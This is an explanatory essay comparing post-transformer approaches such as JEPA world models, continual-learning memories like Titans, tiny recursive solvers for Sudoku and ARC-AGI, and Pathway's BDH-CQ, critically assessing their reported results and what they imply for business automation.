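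Yann LeCun thinks models have a poor grasp of cause and effect because they learn to reproduce raw data. A model that predicts every pixel of a video must guess at details that nobody could know, such as how each leaf outside a window will move. LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, instead predicts an abstract description of the video. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a video into lists of numbers. Another, the predictor, uses these to predict the numbers that the encoder would produce for a hidden part. The encoder can leave out the leaves, since including unpredictable details would make its output harder to predict.

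Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model of this kind at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. LeCun was one of the authors. They hid patches of each video and adjusted the networks to minimise

$$\left\lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \right\rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the visible part of the video, $y$ is the whole video, $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor and $\Delta$ marks the positions of the hidden patches. The double bars add up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual numbers. The encoder could cheat by giving every video the same numbers, which would make prediction perfect and useless. To prevent this, the team produced the targets with $\bar{E}$, a copy of the encoder that changes slowly and that training never adjusts directly.

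The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to predict the effect of a given movement. A user supplies a photograph of the desired result. The software tries hundreds of possible movements in the predictor, keeps those whose predicted outcomes are closest to the photograph, and searches again among similar movements. The robot makes the best movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

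The researchers tested this on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Carry a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Carry a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
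| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Each figure averages ten trials in each laboratory, so the 80% has a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 92%. The team also adapted Cosmos, which predicts the video itself, to control the arm in one of the laboratories. Cosmos failed every pick-and-place trial and needed four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. This gives some support to LeCun's view that predicting pixels wastes effort. But the systems differed in training data and size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

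V-JEPA 2's encoder is a vision transformer, which treats small blocks of video as tokens, and its predictor for the robot is a 24-layer transformer. Its results therefore don't compare transformers with a different architecture. LeCun's alternative changes the training objective and adds a planner, but keeps the attention layers.

Assran and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2's errors accumulate when its predictor builds on its own predictions, which makes long plans unreliable. LeCun attributes the same weakness to language models. For the pick-and-place tasks, Assran's team had to supply two intermediate photographs, one of the robot holding the object and one of the object near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

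### Longer plans and unfamiliar scenes

Picking up a cup to put it on a shelf may require the arm to move away from the shelf first. A planner that always tries to get closer to a photograph of the goal won't do that. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a second model, which plans in larger steps and gives the first one intermediate goals. Given only the goal photograph, the two-level system succeeded on 70% of the cup tasks and 60% of the box tasks, while the original planner failed. The lower-level model had the same architecture and training data in both cases, so this is fairly clean evidence that the gain came from better planning and not from a change to the layers. The test used only ten pairs of starting points and goals.

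Two further systems came out on 5 October 2026, according to French Tech Journal's (2026) page on LeCun's company, AMI Labs. *H-JEPA* (2026) trains several levels together, each predicting further ahead than the one below. The higher levels drop details that change too fast to predict. Together, the levels planned better than a single level and used less computation. On real robot videos, though, the researchers only checked the plans against recordings and have yet to test whether the gains carry over to a working robot.

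*RoboJEPA* (2026) includes tests on a real robot arm, with models from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. Artem Zholus, who also worked on V-JEPA 2, announced it. French Tech Journal reports a claim that planning improves predictably with computing power. If that holds up, LeCun's approach will need scale too. The comparison with rival robot models is loose, because the rivals received written instructions while RoboJEPA received a photograph of the goal. The pick-and-place test also counts a trial as a success however many times the robot drops the object on the way. That is reasonable for measuring research progress, but a buyer with fragile goods would want a stricter test.

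These systems also perform worse in unfamiliar scenes. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which tests several world models on the same tasks, found that most planned much less successfully after mild changes to properties such as colour, shape or background. So replacing word prediction with a JEPA-style objective doesn't by itself make a model generalise well.

A theorem from May 2026 suggests one reason. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a proof by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero that a version of JEPA can recover the true state of a scene, such as an object's position and speed. The proof assumes that these quantities follow a bell-shaped distribution and that the training data covers the possibilities roughly evenly. In tests on a simulated two-joint arm, the model's description accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles when the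 training data covered the arm's positions evenly. When the data came from goal-directed movements, it never accounted for more than half. Business records resemble the second case because they come from people pursuing goals, such as paying invoices.

Developers also can't judge a world model only by how well it predicts the next moment. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) finds that this accuracy is a poor guide to how well a JEPA model plans. Loss has a similar drawback as a measure of a language model's reliability.

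AMI Labs announced $1.03 billion of funding in March 2026. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* pointed out that it had no product or research results of its own at the time. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it was starting with fundamental research and shouldn't be expected to have a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The closest of these systems to office work is VL-JEPA, a model for images and text that LeCun and some of his future colleagues at AMI published in December 2025. According to LeMagIT, it did about as well as slightly larger conventional models while using 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. That would make it cheaper to run, but it is little evidence that it makes fewer serious mistakes.

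The term "world model" also covers approaches other than LeCun's. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, builds models that generate images, video and 3D scenes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes the company's latest model as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer". This transformer generates the detailed images that LeCun wants to avoid predicting.

### Learning the job

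An agent whose weights stay fixed can get better at a particular company's work only through what the software around it stores. Developers can give the agent notes and a long context, retrain it periodically, or build a model whose weights change while it works.

Notes are the simplest option. Their main limitation is space. If an invoice and its correspondence take 1,000 tokens, a company that handles 1,000 invoices a month fills a million-token context in one month, and the software then has to summarise or discard some of the material. But notes make automation easier to trust, because staff can read, correct or delete them, and one customer's notes stay separate from another's. Deleting a bad note stops it from influencing later decisions. An agent could still record something false, such as that a dishonest supplier never needs checking, so a company would have to review important notes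 as carefully as any other change to its procedures.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this kind of external memory can be enough for a task as short as a small game, but they are weaker evidence about a job that lasts years.

Retraining adds new knowledge to a model's weights but may damage the knowledge already there. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues measured this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) by teaching a language model new facts and then testing it on older general-knowledge questions. Its score on the old questions fell by 89% when they updated all the weights, and by 71% when they used a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. When they updated only the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned just as much. Those memory entries were part of a transformer, so the result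 suggests that choosing carefully which weights to change can prevent most of the forgetting without abandoning attention.

Retraining a model separately for every customer would also be expensive. A private copy of the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 376 billion parameters, would take up 376 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. A provider could store a small set of changes for each customer instead, but it would still have to test each set.

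Google's Titans design, published at the end of 2024, changes some weights as the model reads. It adds a small network that serves as a memory. For each token, the memory tries to produce the right value $v_t$ from a key $k_t$, and the software adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Leaving out a term that carries over part of earlier adjustments, the update is

$$M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

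where $\alpha_t$ sets how much the memory forgets and $\theta_t$ how much it learns. Suppose the memory is a single weight of 2, the key is 1 and the value is 5. The memory answers 2, so the squared error is 9 and its gradient is −6. With $\theta_t=0.25$ and $\alpha_t=0.1$, the new weight is 0.9 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.3, which gives a better answer next time. A surprising token produces a large error and therefore a large change.

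Titans extends the running state of a hybrid model by replacing the single matrix with a small network. It keeps ordinary attention for recent text, so it is better described as a modified transformer than a replacement. Google reported that Titans models with fewer than a billion parameters could find details in texts of more than two million tokens. In 2025 some of the same researchers proposed nested learning, which treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. Their example, Hope, updates some memories often and others rarely, so that new information needn't overwrite older knowledge. In Google's comparisons, both designs did better than transformers of similar size. However, remembering details from one long text is a different ability from getting better at a job over several months.

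The clearest measurements of learning during use come from simulated robots. *AdaJEPA* (2026) updates a world model during each task. This nearly doubled the success rate on objects with unfamiliar shapes and did no harm in familiar conditions, but it helped only a little with some changes of colour. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) carries what the model learns in one attempt into the next. The researchers changed how the simulated world responded to the robot, for example by rotating the direction of its movements. JEPA-TTT's average best score across these changes was 0.678, compared with 0.267 for a model with frozen weights and 0.297 for AdaJEPA, which returned to its original weights before each attempt.

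The gap between the two adaptive methods suggests that lasting changes to the weights can be useful, although the methods differ in other ways. In a simulation, the robot can also fail without doing harm while it learns. An agent learning to pay invoices would need someone to tell it which payments were wrong, and may not find out for months. A company could let a copy of the agent learn, test it on a large set of old invoices and deploy it only if it passed. That would be much safer, but close to periodic retraining.

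Jerry Tworek hopes for something better than any of these methods. In the interview that 机器之心 reported, he points out that people learn football by trying, watching the ball and adjusting, while they may learn mathematics by reading definitions and thinking until the ideas connect. Reinforcement learning is much more like the first process than the second. He wants an architecture with its own procedure for deciding what to keep from an experience, how to connect it with existing knowledge and when to change behaviour. He describes well what is missing, but has not yet offered a design that others can test.

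### Sudoku with very small networks

Recursive solvers address a different criticism of language models, that they must write out their reasoning to do many steps in sequence. A recursive solver starts with a rough answer to the whole puzzle and repeatedly passes it through the same small network, improving it each time. It works like a looped transformer, but solves one kind of puzzle instead of writing text.

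*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced the best-known example, HRM. It has 27 million parameters, and *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as two interacting transformer modules. One updates its state quickly and the other more slowly. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, followed later in 2025. It replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network and did better:

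| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| TRM | about 7 million | 87% | 45% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not disclosed | – | 75.0% | 31.1% |

Sudoku-Extreme is a collection of very hard puzzles, and both small models trained on only 1,000 of them, plus many rearranged versions. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) notes that every large reasoning model tested on it scored 0%, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. But the comparison isn't controlled, because only the small models were trained specifically on Sudoku. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than the small models on ARC-AGI, but that comparison isn't controlled either, because the small models attempted the public puzzles and Gemini the semi-private ones. Newer large models solve nearly all the puzzles in both sets.

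ARC Prize examined HRM in August 2025 in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. When the foundation replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about five points of HRM's. Repeatedly refining the answer mattered much more. Going from one pass to eight roughly doubled the score. Most of the performance also came from training on the worked examples of the puzzles in the test. When the foundation trained HRM on these alone, its score on the public set fell only from 41% to 31%.

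When HRM answers a new puzzle, it receives a label for the puzzle instead of reading the puzzle's examples. It relies on what it learned about that label in training, so someone has to retrain it for each new puzzle. An invoice agent built this way would need training on each new kind of rule before applying it.

In TRM, a design without attention did better on one task, Sudoku. The best Sudoku version replaces attention with a simpler network that mixes information across the fixed grid, while the version with attention scored about 75%. But on a set of large mazes, the version without attention failed completely, and the version with attention solved about 85%. Sudoku always has 81 cells in the same arrangement, while business documents have no such fixed layout, which is one reason attention is useful for them.

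Zuzanna Stamirowska, who runs the AI company Pathway, argues in TechRadar's *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs* that failures on Sudoku show a structural limit of the transformer. She accepts that a language model with tools can write a program to solve the puzzle, but says this doesn't work when the rules depend on interpretation. That is a fair point about many business rules. But Sudoku doesn't involve interpretation, so a high score on it isn't evidence that her preferred architecture would handle such rules any better.

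### Pathway's model

Pathway calls its design, Dragon Hatchling, post-transformer. Stamirowska told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that transformers are poorly suited to dealing with time and to learning from experience. The company's latest system, BDH-CQ, reads a puzzle's examples one after another, stores them in a running memory and then works on the answer without writing out any reasoning. Unlike HRM, it can attempt a new puzzle without retraining.

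In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) report that a version with 150 million parameters solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at a cost of $0.0007 each. ARC Prize listed a cost about 57 times as high for GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 34.2% at its low reasoning setting. After OpenAI cut its prices, Luna cost about 11 times as much. Pathway's $0.0007 covers only processor rental, whereas OpenAI's price also has to cover its other expenses and any profit.

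The result is interesting for such a small model, but for now it is a vendor's claim. The paper describes an independent audit that reproduced the score, but the auditors were co-authors and had no access to the weights. Pathway also keeps the exact update rules and the full training recipe secret. Some of the training puzzles are private too, so outsiders can't check how closely they resemble the test. The paper also reports 59% on ConceptARC, another set of puzzles, but lists ConceptARC among the model's training data.

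The most useful results came from problems longer than the examples. The model saw examples of putting two to four coloured bars in order, then had to order more bars. It was nearly perfect with five bars, but solved only 8 of 24 problems with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. In a follow-up test with eight bars, it solved none of the 24 problems when all the examples were short, and 13 when one example also had eight bars. On a simpler task, extending a line to an edge, it made no mistakes even when the distances were much longer than in the examples. Some rules carried over to longer cases and others didn't, much as researchers found in small transformers, so leaving out the standard transformer design didn't remove the problem.

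BDH-CQ is also closer to other designs than "post-transformer" suggests. Engdahl and colleagues say its underlying layers use linear attention, as do some hybrid language models. Pathway presents continual learning as one of its aims, but BDH-CQ's weights don't change while it solves puzzles. Its experience is stored in the running memory instead.

### The cost of a fair trial

A small model can look promising for reasons that disappear at a larger size. A design suited to grids has an advantage when trained on only 1,000 puzzles, but a more general network may match it when trained on trillions of tokens. More capacity can hurt when data is scarce, as when TRM did worse on Sudoku with four layers than with two. Small models can also understate a design's advantage, as they did for the transformer, whose lead over the LSTM was fairly modest at small sizes and grew with scale.

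Repeated computation also takes a lot of compute when the network and dataset are large. Running a small network sixteen times on a Sudoku grid takes very little, but running a large one sixteen times on each of the 15.1 trillion tokens in K2-Horizon's first stage of pretraining would take roughly sixteen times as much compute as running it once. In experiments on looped language models, the benefit of each repeat did not justify the extra compute, so a developer would need a strong reason to use so many.

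Hardware makes it harder to compare new designs with transformers. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for the way an idea can win because it suits the available machines. Today's AI processors are best at multiplying large matrices in parallel, which is most of what a transformer does in training. Engineers have also spent years writing fast software for attention. If a new design used the same processors only a third as efficiently, it would get a third as much computation in the same training time. A poor result could then be due to unfinished software rather than a flaw in the design.

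Rohan Anil, Tworek's co-founder, accepts part of this constraint. According to 机器之心, he thinks an architecture that can't run efficiently on real hardware has no practical value, however good it is in theory. For this reason, their company, Core Automation, has put its architecture, training and systems engineers on one team. Anil also wants to design pretraining and reinforcement learning together, because the two use processors very differently. To fully test a new design, a laboratory would therefore have to compare how well it predicts text and also run reinforcement learning on both the new model and a comparable transformer.

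Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the new companies are close to such a trial. Core Automation has described its requirements and the problems it wants to solve, but the interview gives no architecture or test scores. Safe Superintelligence won't discuss the principle that Ilya Sutskever thinks is missing. Pathway has published scores but keeps important details secret. On its website, AMI Labs promises systems with persistent memory that can plan and are "controllable and safe". It plans to release open-source code, which would make its claims easier to check. The JEPA results so far involve mostly robot arms and simulations, so a company that wants to automate invoice processing can't yet learn much from them.
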